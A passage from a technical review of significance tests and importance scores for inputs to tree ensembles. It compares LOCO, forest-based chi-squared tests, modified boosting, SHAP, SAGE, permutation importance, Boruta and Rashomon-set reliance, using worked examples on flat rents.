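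When the outcome was linear in the inputs, the covariance measure, LOCO, masking with the average and permutation tests performed about equally well. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, compared with coefficients of up to 4, so the formula predicts little difference for most inputs. When the outcome was a sum of non-linear effects, the covariance measure found more relevant inputs than LOCO, but only among those that met the condition. Two of the eight effects, a square and a cosine, did not meet it because they were symmetric around zero, which made their covariance zero.

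When most of the effects were interactions, all the methods missed most of the relevant inputs. The covariance measure could hardly have done better. If the inputs are independent, its true value is zero for six of the eight relevant inputs, because effects such as X₆X₇X₈ and cos(X₃ + X₄) cancel out.

LOCO has no such limit in theory, so it more likely failed because of the models. Zheng and Raskutti used the default settings of the R package gbm, which limit each tree to a single split. A sum of such trees can't represent interactions. Deeper trees might have helped, but tree depth can't fully explain the failure, since the methods also performed poorly with neural networks.

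Two further simulations, with 50 runs each, tested how robust the results were. In one, an irrelevant input had a correlation of up to 0.9 with a relevant one. The covariance measure always found the relevant input, whereas LOCO was more sensitive to the correlation and made more false discoveries. In the other, the inputs had heavy-tailed distributions, and the covariance measure again found more relevant inputs than LOCO, with a lower rate of false discoveries. With 500 inputs, 40 of them relevant, the covariance measure did only slightly better than LOCO when the relation was linear and about equally well when it wasn't.

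Zheng and Raskutti used each test to select inputs from real datasets, then measured how well a model with only those inputs predicted. When predicting the logarithm of the price for 1,863 Airbnb listings in Quebec City, boosted trees had a mean squared error of 0.251 with the inputs chosen by the covariance measure and 0.296 with those chosen by LOCO. The covariance measure generally selected more inputs, so LOCO probably missed some useful ones. This comparison can't show how many of the additional inputs were irrelevant, because an irrelevant input often does little harm to predictions. In a dataset on social media use and productivity, the errors were nearly the same, at 91.2 and 91.9.

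The covariance measure takes about twice as long as LOCO. It fits two models for each input, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the input itself, so p inputs require 2p fits, compared with p + 1 for LOCO. On the dataset with 280 inputs, where a boosted model took about 10 seconds to fit, that would be 560 fits instead of 281, or about 93 minutes instead of 47.

### Tests built on the theory of forests

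The tests so far treat the ensemble as a black box. Mentch and Hooker's *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests* (2016) uses the structure of the forest instead. In their version, each tree is trained on a random subsample of k training cases, drawn without replacement. The forest's prediction for a flat is then the average of the predictions from trees trained on many subsets of size k.

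Statisticians call such an average a U-statistic. The sample variance is one example, since it is half the squared difference between two values, averaged over all pairs. U-statistics are approximately normal under known conditions, and Mentch and Hooker extend this theory to forests. Their result requires k to grow more slowly than √n. With 10,000 training flats, √n is 100, so each tree is trained on very little data.

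To test an input, the analyst grows trees with and without it on the same subsamples and compares the two forests' predictions for N chosen flats. Let d be the list of N differences and Σ its estimated covariance matrix. The test statistic is

dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d,

which approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom if the two forests have the same expected predictions. For a single flat, this is the square of an ordinary z statistic.

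The test compares predictions, not losses, so it doesn't need the rents of the N flats. A significant result shows that the input changes the forest's predictions, but not that it improves them. Removing even an irrelevant column can change the splits the algorithm chooses, and with enough data the test could detect this.

Most of the computation goes into estimating Σ. The analyst needs to know how much a single training case moves the predictions, which means growing many trees on samples that all include that case, then repeating this for other cases. With 50 such cases and 1,000 trees for each, this takes 50,000 trees with the input and another 50,000 without it. N also has to stay small, because a large covariance matrix is hard to estimate well enough to invert.

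Coleman, Peng and Mentch (2022), in *Scalable and Efficient Hypothesis Testing with Random Forests*, avoid estimating Σ. They grow one forest on the original data and another on a copy with the tested column shuffled, then compare the two forests' errors on a test set. Next, they pool the trees, split them at random into two new forests, and compute the difference in error again. They repeat this random split many times, and the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the original one.

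The exchanges take little computation because the analyst can store every tree's predictions. With 500 trees in each forest and 1,000 test flats, that is a million numbers, and each exchange only requires averaging them in a new way. If the column is irrelevant, a tree grown on its real values should predict no better than one grown on shuffled values, which is why the test can exchange trees between the two forests.

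That argument holds only approximately, for two reasons. First, an irrelevant column that is correlated with a relevant one can still help a forest, because each split considers only a few random inputs and the relevant one may not be among them. Shuffling removes this help, so the test may reject even though the column adds nothing to the other inputs. Second, for one fixed training part, the real and the shuffled column almost never give exactly the same expected error, so the test will detect the difference if the analyst grows enough trees. The same problem arises with two ensembles that differ only in their random seeds.

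### A limit theorem for modified boosting

Exchanging trees makes little sense for boosting, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Fang and colleagues instead extend Mentch and Hooker's chi-squared test to boosting, and change the boosting algorithm to make this possible.

They start from Boulevard, an algorithm by Zhou and Hooker. Where standard software such as XGBoost adds up the trees, Boulevard multiplies their average by the learning rate λ. After b rounds,

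prediction = (λ/b) × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree b).

Each new tree changes the average less than the one before, so the predictions settle down and, in theory, the analyst doesn't need to stop early. But they settle at the wrong value. Suppose the agency measures rents from their average, and a flat's true value is f. Once the prediction has settled at F, new trees fit the remaining residual f − F, so the average tree also predicts f − F. This gives F = λ(f − F), and therefore

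F = λ / (1 + λ) × f.

Since λ is at most 1, a flat worth 200 euros more than the average gets a prediction at most 100 euros above the average. Multiplying the predictions by two or more would correct this, but would increase their random errors by the same factor.

Fang and colleagues reduce the problem with dropout, which leaves out each earlier tree with probability p when the algorithm computes the residuals. New trees fit f − qF, where q = 1 − p, and the prediction settles at λ / (1 + λq) × f. With λ = 1 and p = 0.95, this is 95% of the true value, so the final correction multiplies the predictions by 1.05 instead of 2. The variance of the corrected predictions is smaller by a factor of 3.6. A second version grows several trees in parallel in every round and needs no correction.

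If the splits don't depend on the training outcomes, the final prediction for a flat is a weighted sum of the training rents, with weights that depend on how often the flat shares a leaf with each training flat. The variance of the prediction is the noise variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which the analyst can calculate. For the test, the analyst fits the full ensemble on one half of the training data and the reduced ensemble on the other half, and compares their predictions for m further cases. The analyst uses the weights to calculate the covariance matrix of the m differences, and the test statistic has the same form as Mentch and Hooker's.

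Calculating the weights takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of flats makes it take eight times as long. Fang and colleagues give a faster version that uses s sampled training cases and r sampled test cases and takes time proportional to ns(r + s) + r³. For 10,000 flats with s = 200 and r = 100, this is about 1,700 times less work, ignoring constant factors.

The limit theorem is also less useful with many inputs. In the theory, the standard error of a prediction shrinks like n^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the standard error therefore takes 256 times as much data with three inputs and about four million times as much with ten. The test combines evidence from many cases, so it can have power even when each prediction is imprecise, but the theory gives little reason to expect high power with many inputs.

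Fang and colleagues checked the test on simulated data in which the outcome was 4x₁ − x₂² plus, in some runs, an effect of x₃. They report that the test controlled the Type I error and that its power rose quickly with the sample size. But each error rate comes from only 30 trials. A test with a true Type I error of 10% would produce three or fewer false rejections in 30 trials about 65% of the time, so the simulation can't distinguish 5% from 10%.

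The simulation also used λ = 1 and a dropout rate of 95%, so each new tree corrected for only about one in twenty of the earlier trees. Fang and colleagues note that with λ = 1, their algorithm becomes a kind of random forest as the dropout rate approaches 100%. The evidence therefore comes from an ensemble closer to a random forest than to an ordinary boosted ensemble. They also found that the test loses power at low dropout rates, where the algorithm is more like boosting.

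An agency that already uses XGBoost can't apply the test to its existing model. It would have to switch to the modified algorithm, though this might not reduce accuracy much. On nine real datasets, the modified algorithms were competitive with XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests. No method was best on all nine, although XGBoost was consistently strong.

### A benchmark with 300 cases

In *Semi-knockoffs*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared several kinds of test on ordinary gradient boosting. They ran 50 simulations, each with 300 cases and 50 inputs. A quarter of the inputs had linear effects, and neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.6.

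With so few cases, holding some back for testing weakened the model. The boosted model explained 91% of the variance when it trained on all the cases, but 88.6% when it trained on only part of them, so the unexplained share rose by about a quarter. Semi-knockoffs compare two dummy values and can use every case for both training and testing. They found noticeably more relevant inputs than the holdout randomization test, which needs the split.

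The LOCO tests did worse. The version with separate test cases for the two models lost power and was the only method that failed to control the Type I error. The version with a wider standard error controlled it but was too conservative to find many of the relevant inputs. These results agree with the earlier simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues but not with those of Chen and colleagues. They are the most direct evidence on boosted trees.

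The distilled conditional randomization test was among the most powerful methods. It uses a flexible model to predict the outcome from all inputs except the one being tested, and then checks whether that input explains the residuals. But it had little power in a second simulation, where only one input mattered and another was a noisy copy of it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues explain that the flexible model used the copy to predict most of what the relevant input could have explained. On the breast cancer data, the distilled test made no discoveries with gradient boosting.

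In the simulation with the noisy copy, LOCO had no power with either repair. The signal was strong enough to detect, since the basic test would need only about 50 test cases with the best possible predictors. The only LOCO test with power applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the paired losses.

The loss from splitting the data depends on the model as well as on the number of cases. When Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeated the first simulation with a neural network, it explained 96.3% of the variance with a split and 96.5% without, and the holdout randomization test had full power. With gradient boosting on heavy-tailed inputs, splitting lowered the explained variance from 73.7% to 68.8%. They found the gain from not splitting especially clear in the smaller samples, which had as few as 100 cases.

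## How do the tests compare with gain, permutation importance and SHAP?

Gain, permutation importance and SHAP usually take less computation than a significance test, but none of them shows whether an input's importance could be due to chance. Gain describes how the algorithm built the trees, while SHAP describes the fitted model's predictions, whether or not they are accurate. Permutation importance and a fourth score, SAGE, measure how much the model's accuracy depends on each input.

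### Four scores for the same trees

Suppose the letting agency's flats differ only in whether they have a balcony and a lift, and all four combinations are equally common. In the first city, flats with both a balcony and a lift cost 80 euros more than any other flat. The second city has the same 80-euro premium, but a balcony also adds 10 euros, with or without a lift. The balcony therefore matters more in the second city, and the lift matters equally in both.

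A tree with two splits can learn either pattern exactly. In the first city, the two inputs tie for the first split. Suppose the algorithm splits on the lift first, and then on the balcony among the flats with a lift. In the second city, the balcony gives the better first split, so the algorithm splits on the balcony first and then on the lift.

The gain of an input is the total reduction in training loss at its splits. For squared error, it adds up the quantity that the algorithm maximizes when it chooses each split:

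gain(j) = sum over all splits on j of (n_L × n_R) / (n_L + n_R) × (ȳ_L − ȳ_R)².

With 400 flats in the first city, the balcony split separates 100 flats from 100 others whose average rent is 80 euros higher. Its gain is 50 × 80² = 320,000, or 800 for each of the 400 flats.

Permutation importance is the rise in the average loss when the analyst shuffles the input's column and queries the same model again:

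PI(j) = average of L(f(X with X_j shuffled), Y) − average of L(f(X), Y).

Shuffling changes the balcony value for half of the flats. In the first city, this affects the prediction only if the flat has a lift, and the error is then 80 euros, so the importance is 80²/4 = 1,600.

SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The SHAP value of input j is

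φ_j = average over all orders of the inputs of [v(S with j added) − v(S)],

where S contains the inputs that come before j. In the first city, the average flat costs 20 euros more than the cheapest. Learning that a flat has a lift raises the expected premium to 40 euros, and learning that it also has a balcony raises it to 80. The balcony adds 40 euros in this order and 20 in the other, so its SHAP value is 30. The usual global score is the average absolute SHAP value over all flats, here 20 euros. Averaging over every order would be slow with many inputs, but *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a fast exact algorithm for tree ensembles.

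*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) introduced SAGE, which uses the same average over orders but defines v(S) as the reduction in expected loss from knowing S. *iSAGE* (2023) explains that the values add up to the model's improvement over always predicting the mean. In the first city that improvement is 1,200. The balcony contributes 400 if it comes first and 800 if it comes second, so its SAGE value is 600.

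| Score | Balcony, first city | Balcony, second city | Lift, first city | Lift, second city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per flat | 800 | 625 | 400 | 800 |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Average absolute SHAP (euros) | 20 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| SAGE | 600 | 825 | 600 | 600 |
| LOCO | 800 | 1,025 | 800 | 800 |

Only gain gives the balcony a lower score in the second city. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, call such scores inconsistent and argue that this casts doubt on any comparison between inputs. The order of the splits causes the inconsistency here, because whichever input comes second gets all the credit for the combination of the two.

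Permutation importance is exactly twice the LOCO score in this table. The factor of two holds for the best predictor under squared loss if the inputs are independent. Du and colleagues show that it also holds for correlated inputs if each input's replacement values come from its distribution given the other inputs.

Gain uses the outcomes of the training cases. Permutation importance and SAGE also need outcomes, preferably those of test cases. SHAP uses no outcomes once the model is trained, so replacing every rent in the test part with a random number would leave the SHAP values unchanged. None of the four scores comes with a null distribution, which would show how large the score of an irrelevant input is likely to be.

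### Why random numbers receive gain

Even a split on random numbers almost always lowers the training loss, so a useless column can have positive gain. This inflates gain most for columns with many distinct values, because they offer more splits to choose from. With data on 1,000 flats, a yes/no column allows one split, a column with five categories allows 15, and a column of random numbers allows 999. The best of 999 useless splits usually lowers the training loss more than the only split on a useless yes/no column.

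*Just Add Noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) proves that if no input is related to the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous input rather than a categorical one approaches 1 as the sample grows. It also analyses an example with relevant inputs, Y = X + Z + noise, where X is continuous, Z takes two values, and all three terms have variance 1. After splitting on Z, a fully grown tree can only split on X, so it uses X to fit the noise. X therefore gets two thirds of the gain and Z gets one third, although they affect the outcome equally.

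Their remedy is to add a random number between −0.0001 and 0.0001 to every value of a categorical column coded in whole numbers. The categories remain distinct, but the column now allows as many splits as a continuous one. In the example, each input then gets half of the gain. On data from 306 bladder cancer patients, random forests gave the cancer's stage, an established predictor of survival, a median rank of 36 among 425 inputs without the noise and 1 with it.

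The correction helped boosted trees less. In simulations with 200 cases and 50 inputs, Li and Melikechi measured how often a relevant input scored higher than an irrelevant one. In the simplest setting, the correction raised this rate from 80% to 94% for random forests, while the rate for XGBoost went from 86% to 84%. The correction helped XGBoost more when they combined XGBoost's gain scores with a selection method that aims to control the false discovery rate. They added 25 shuffled columns to a thyroid dataset, and the method selected an average of 2.7 of these columns without the correction and 0.3 with it.

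The correction makes the comparison between inputs fairer, but it doesn't reduce the gain of an irrelevant input to zero. Li and Melikechi prove that if all inputs are continuous, interchangeable and unrelated to the outcome, each has the same expected share of the gain, so ten such inputs would average 10% each.

### Permutation creates cases that don't exist

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the other inputs as well as with the outcome. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

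When such a case falls where there are no data, the tree uses a leaf that extends from the nearest cases on one side or the other, so the leaf's average may come from cases that differ greatly from the new one in both inputs.

Suppose that half of all flats are small, with one or two rooms and a rent of 700 euros, and half are large, with four or five rooms and a rent of 1,500. Only the area affects the rent, but the number of rooms separates the two groups equally well, so half of the trees in a forest split on the area and half on the rooms. For real flats, all the trees agree. Shuffling the rooms gives half of the small flats four or five rooms and half of the large flats one or two. For these flats, half of the trees predict 700 euros and half predict 1,500, so the forest predicts 1,100 and is wrong by 400. The permutation importance of rooms is therefore 400²/2 = 80,000, all of it from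 combinations of area and rooms that no real flat has.

Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten inputs and a linear outcome. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of them were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. A linear regression kept the correct order because it extrapolates linearly and the true relation was linear. The error therefore requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model.

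Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and refitting the model, or shuffling the input conditionally on the others, as in the conditional permutation test. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also attribute the problem to extrapolation. They propose a conditional score and a method based on knockoffs, which are artificial inputs that preserve the correlations.

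### A large SHAP value with no effect on the loss

Suppose the agency fits a tree with a single split to 20 flats, ten with a balcony and ten without. Among flats of the same kind, rents vary at random with a standard deviation of 100 euros. In the population, a balcony adds 50 euros on average, but in these 20 flats the average difference happens to be 100. The tree therefore predicts 50 euros above the average for a flat with a balcony and 50 below for one without, so every SHAP value is 50 or −50.

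The best predictions would be only 25 euros above or below the average. On new flats, the tree's predictions are 25 euros away from these, which adds 625 to the unavoidable squared error of 10,000. A model without the balcony column predicts the average for every flat, so it is also 25 euros away and has the same squared error of 10,625. The balcony has a large SHAP value, yet leaving it out does not change the held-out loss. If balconies had no effect on rents, the same tree would have the same SHAP values, but using the column would increase the squared error by 2,500.

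*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) describes a similar example, in which a boosted model was given a column of noise as an input. For an observation near the median prediction, the noise had a larger SHAP value than one of the real inputs, probably because the model relied too heavily on the noise in that region.

Conversely, an input with tiny SHAP values can be significant if the test part is large. Suppose a balcony adds only 5 euros and the ensemble has learned this exactly, so the SHAP values are 2.5 or −2.5. Leaving out the column raises the squared error by 0.06%, from 10,000 to 10,006.25. With 40,000 test flats the standard error is 2.5, so the expected z is 2.5, for a one-sided p-value of 0.006.

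### Which scores are zero for an irrelevant input?

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a minimal axiom that an importance score should be zero exactly when the input is conditionally independent of the outcome. They apply the axiom to the score's value for the best possible predictor. They assume that no input duplicates others and that the outcome is either a yes/no variable or a function of the inputs plus independent noise.

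LOCO and permutation importance satisfy the axiom under these assumptions. SAGE satisfies it if it draws the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, but not if it draws them from their conditional distribution. For example, suppose Y = βX₁ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Knowing X₂ alone reduces the squared error by 0.36β², but once X₁ is known, X₂ reduces it no further. Conditional SAGE averages these two reductions and gives X₂ a value of 0.18β².

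Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is for, as with the corrections to LOCO. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that satisfying the Shapley axioms doesn't by itself make a score suitable for choosing inputs, and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

If the best predictor ignores an input, shuffling that input's column can't change its predictions, however unrealistic the shuffled cases are. This contradicts the common view that permutation importance reflects only an input's separate relation with the outcome. A fitted ensemble, however, may still use the input. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases in which an irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.9 with the only relevant one. Far from the training data, the forests' predictions changed with both inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues used gradient boosting on 5,000 cases, with a correlation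 of 0.6 between neighbouring inputs, and found that the permutation importance of an irrelevant input was about zero. The two results are compatible, since more data and weaker correlations make it easier for a model to learn which input matters.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid test for whether permutation importance is zero, even when it should be. An ordinary t-test fails to control Type I error, especially when inputs are highly correlated, because of the same degeneracy that affects the basic LOCO test.

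The next table compares the scores with the main tests from the earlier sections. The third column gives the number of models to fit, besides the original ensemble, when there are p inputs.

| Score or test | Question | Extra fits | Error guarantee | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | How much did splits on the input reduce the training loss? | 0 | None | Credit depends on which input the trees split on |
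| Permutation importance | How much does the loss rise with shuffled values? | 0 | None | Score depends on unrealistic cases |
| Average absolute SHAP | How far does the input move predictions? | 0 | None | Order can change when the model is retrained |
| Conditional SAGE | What share of the accuracy goes to the input? | 0 if the other inputs are simulated; up to 2^p if models are refitted | None for the usual estimate | Irrelevant inputs can get credit |
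| LOCO test, repaired | Does the best predictor need the input? | p | Large samples, if the learner converges fast enough | Little power for near-copies |
| Masking test (AICO) | Does a reference value usually worsen the prediction? | 0 | Exact for the fitted model, apart from ties | Can be significant despite a copy |
| Holdout randomization test | Does the input add information about the outcome? | p models of the inputs | Exact if the input's conditional distribution is known | Little power for near-copies |

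### Attaching p-values to the scores

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, add p-values to SHAP in three steps:

1. Rank the inputs by their average absolute SHAP values and keep the top k.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the ensemble's own predictions from these k inputs.
3. Report each coefficient with a confidence interval and a p-value.

The linear regression is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the ensemble. Its p-values test whether a coefficient is zero in the best linear approximation to the ensemble. The regression doesn't use the real outcomes, so its p-values can't show that an input improves predictions. For the tree fitted to 20 flats, the surrogate would fit perfectly, with a standard error of zero. The balcony would be as significant as an input can be, although it has no effect on the held-out loss.

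An input can also have large SHAP values and a coefficient of zero, as the year of construction might if very old and very new buildings are both expensive. Kim and colleagues prove that this is possible. They present the table as a description of the model's behaviour and say that the p-values are not adjusted for the selection in step 1. They checked the confidence intervals, whose nominal coverage appears to be 95%, on seven real datasets with simulated outcomes. The intervals contained the target coefficient 97% to 100% of the time on six datasets, but only 75% of the time on the seventh, which covers Californian house prices.

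*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes a test that does use the outcomes. It treats the trained model as fixed and regresses the outcomes of test cases on the SHAP values of all the inputs. An input is significant if its SHAP values help predict the outcome once the other inputs' SHAP values are known. This still differs from a test of the loss. In the example of the 20 flats, the regression would show outcomes changing by half as much as the SHAP values. With enough test flats, the balcony would be significant, because the regression can correct the tree's exaggeration, whereas the loss penalizes that exaggeration.

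Boruta, a method originally designed for random forests, compares the inputs with artificial irrelevant ones. *Embedded all relevant feature selection with Random Ferns* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Add a shuffled copy of every input, called a shadow.
2. Fit the forest and compute the importance of all the inputs and shadows.
3. Give a hit to each real input that scores higher than the best shadow.
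4. Repeat with new shadows, and use a binomial test to check whether an input's share of hits differs from one half.

Boruta then confirms the inputs with significantly more hits and rejects those with significantly fewer. *Effect of hyperparameters on variable selection in random forests* (2023) adds a Bonferroni correction. With ten inputs and a one-sided level of 5%, an input needs at least 17 hits in 20 rounds.

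Boruta's binomial test treats the rounds as independent coin tosses, but every round uses the same cases. If an irrelevant column happens to be related to rents in this dataset, it can outscore the shadows repeatedly, and running more rounds will only lower its p-value. The test therefore measures how consistently an input outscores the shadows on these data, but doesn't control the chance of a false finding in the population.

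Boruta is also designed to select every input related to the outcome, including redundant ones. Shuffling removes a shadow's correlation with the other inputs, so an input that repeats part of another can easily score higher than a shadow. For example, Boruta would normally confirm both columns of floor area, although neither is necessary by LOCO's measure.

*LLpowershap* (2024) describes related methods that use SHAP values. BorutaShap replaces the forest's importance score with SHAP. Another method shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model many times and compares the real SHAP values with those from the shuffled data. Its null hypothesis is that no input is related to the outcome, which is usually far from the truth when an analyst wants to test one input among several useful ones.

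Conditional inference trees build the p-values into training. At each node, the algorithm tests every input against the outcome by shuffling the outcomes, picks the input with the smallest p-value, and only then looks for a threshold. Inputs with many distinct values therefore lose most of their advantage. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, prove that the test controls the Type I error at a single node fixed in advance. The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole tree, because earlier splits on the same outcomes determine which cases reach later nodes. Forests of these trees, which ranked inputs by total gain rather than by p-value, placed fourth among 17 methods for choosing inputs on 22 classification datasets.

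### Why rankings of collinear inputs change

Analysts often report importance scores as a ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of collinear inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the scores in each model, a stable one is the same for every retrained model, and a complete one has no ties.

They assume that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a higher score and another that gives the second a higher score. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, say floor area ahead of rooms. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model. But rooms scores higher in at least one model, and the ranking is not faithful to that model. They verified this proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

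The argument applies to any score calculated separately for each model, so it also covers rankings by loss difference or p-value. An advantage of tests is that they don't require a ranking, so the agency can test area and rooms as a group without ranking one above the other.

The theorem doesn't show how often the order changes. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Part of the variation came from splitting the data differently for each model. When every model used the same training and test sets, the number of unstable pairs (those with a flip rate above 10%) fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

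In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair among their correlated inputs. Because a single unstable pair is enough, datasets with many inputs have more chances to qualify. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for the rest.

Highly correlated inputs can still have a stable ranking. On 32,581 loans from Lending Club, two inputs had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never became unstable because one was about three times as important as the other. Stability also depends on the importance score. On the breast cancer data, 41% of pairs were unstable under SHAP and 91% under permutation importance.

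Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order of the inputs remains uncertain. If two inputs' scores differ by Δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ between models, averaging over about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models keeps the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5% or less. When Δ is half of σ, that is 11 models.

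For inputs that are almost equally important, 25 models may be too few. The flip rate of the two breast cancer measurements was still 30% when Caraker and colleagues averaged 25 models. It was zero for 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they had no second average to compare with the first.

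## What can go wrong when a test result is read as a fact about the model?

A valid p-value applies to particular models or a particular population, so it can still lead to a wrong conclusion about another model, another city or the causes of the outcome. An audit can also mislead if it tests a column that the model never received, because that test can't show whether other columns stand in for it.

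### "The input was significant, so the deployed model uses it"

A LOCO test compares two newly trained models, and the deployed model may be neither of them. Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, where X₁, X₂ and the noise each have variance 1, and X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.95. Removing X₁ raises the best predictor's squared error from 1 to 1.0975. If both models are the best possible predictors, a LOCO test can detect this increase with 80% power using only about 270 test cases. But the deployed model might be 0.95 × X₂, which ignores X₁ and has a squared error only about 10% higher than the best predictor's.

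Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the term "algorithm reliance" for the comparison of refitted models. They point out that it depends on two models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the input. For a single fixed model f, they define model reliance as

MR(f) = expected loss with X₁ switched / expected loss with the real X₁,

where switching gives each case the X₁ value of another case drawn at random. This is permutation importance written as a ratio. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that switching doubles the loss.

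To measure how much model reliance (MR) can vary among accurate models, the analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR in this set.

In the example, the class is all linear models and ε is 0.1. The table shows the best predictor and two models at the ends of the range.

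| Model | Squared error | Squared error with X₁ switched | Model reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 × X₂ | 1.0975 | 1.0975 | 1 |
| X₁ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2X₁ − X₂ | 1.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |

Model class reliance therefore runs from 1 to about 8.1. If the lower end were well above 1, the analyst could infer that any sufficiently accurate model in the class relies on X₁. If the upper end were close to 1, the analyst could drop X₁ with little loss of accuracy, whichever model in the class they used next.

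Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't examine the tool, but they had its violent recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained flexible kernel regressions on 500 cases to predict the scores, and used the other 2,873 to estimate reliance. The Rashomon set included models with errors up to about 10% above the reference model's.

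| Measure | Age, prior offences and felony charge | Race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 2.78 | 1.09 |
| Algorithm reliance (refitting) | 1.87 | 0.94 |
| Model class reliance | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.62 to 3.96 | 1.00 to 1.73 |

Refitting without race and sex reduced the error by about 6%, so a one-sided LOCO test on these losses would have found no evidence that race and sex matter. The range, however, doesn't rule out an almost equally accurate model whose error rises by as much as 56% when race and sex are switched. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in the COMPAS score and matter less than the other three inputs. Their conclusion depends on an assumption that nobody can check without access to COMPAS, namely that at least one accurate model in their class relies on race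 and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies.

The same variation occurs among trees. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) examined near-optimal small decision trees for predicting recidivism and scaled each input's permutation importance from 0 (not important) to 1 (most important). For two inputs describing prior offences, the scores ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the tree. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the single best tree with rankings from 10,000 near-optimal trees. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) reached 0.7 on only five datasets. It reached 0.7 on 17 datasets when the best 100 trees were used instead of one, so using a moderate number of models already helps a good deal.

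Such differences can affect individuals. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated inputs. When the model is retrained with new random seeds, each can rank first by SHAP about half the time, so the main reason the lender gives a rejected applicant could depend on the seed. To make a claim about the deployed model, an analyst has to test that saved model, for instance by masking the input or drawing replacement values for it.

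### "The input was not significant, so it is irrelevant"

A large p-value may only mean that the test part was too small. Suppose 1,000 test flats give the letting agency a mean loss difference of 0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The p-value is 0.26, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.008 to 0.016. If the full ensemble's squared error is 0.50, the data are compatible with a rise of about 3% without the input, so an agency that would care about a 2% rise can't rule one out. With 10,000 test flats and the same mean and standard deviation, the upper end would fall to 0.008, or 1.6%, and the agency could reasonably drop the input. Reporting the interval shows how large a rise the data allow, though it describes only the two fitted ensembles.

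Tables with many columns make the problem worse. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, warns that most tests lose power sharply as the number of other inputs grows, even if the underlying relation stays the same. For the classical test of partial correlation (the correlation left after a linear adjustment for k other inputs), precision depends on n − k − 3, where n is the number of cases. With 100 cases and five other inputs, the test has 80% power to detect a partial correlation of about 0.28, but with 80 other inputs the correlation must be about 0.59 for the same power.

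More data won't help if the learner can't represent the effect, as with the one-split trees in the earlier example of two yes/no inputs that matter only in combination. A short calculation shows why. Let Y = X₁ × X₂, where the two inputs are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The ensemble can only produce a sum h₁(X₁) + h₂(X₂), and neither part is correlated with Y. For the first part,

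E[X₁X₂ × h₁(X₁)] = E[X₂] × E[X₁ × h₁(X₁)] = 0,

since X₂ has mean zero, and the same holds for the second part with the roles reversed. The true loss difference is therefore zero, as it is for the product of any independent inputs that are symmetric around zero.

Trees with two or more levels can represent the product of X₁ and X₂, but the algorithm may not find it. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) explain why in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*. A tree-growing algorithm scores each input by its own relation to the outcome among the cases in the current branch. Neither X₁ nor X₂ shows such a relation until the tree has split on the other, so both look like noise until the tree happens to split on one of them by chance.

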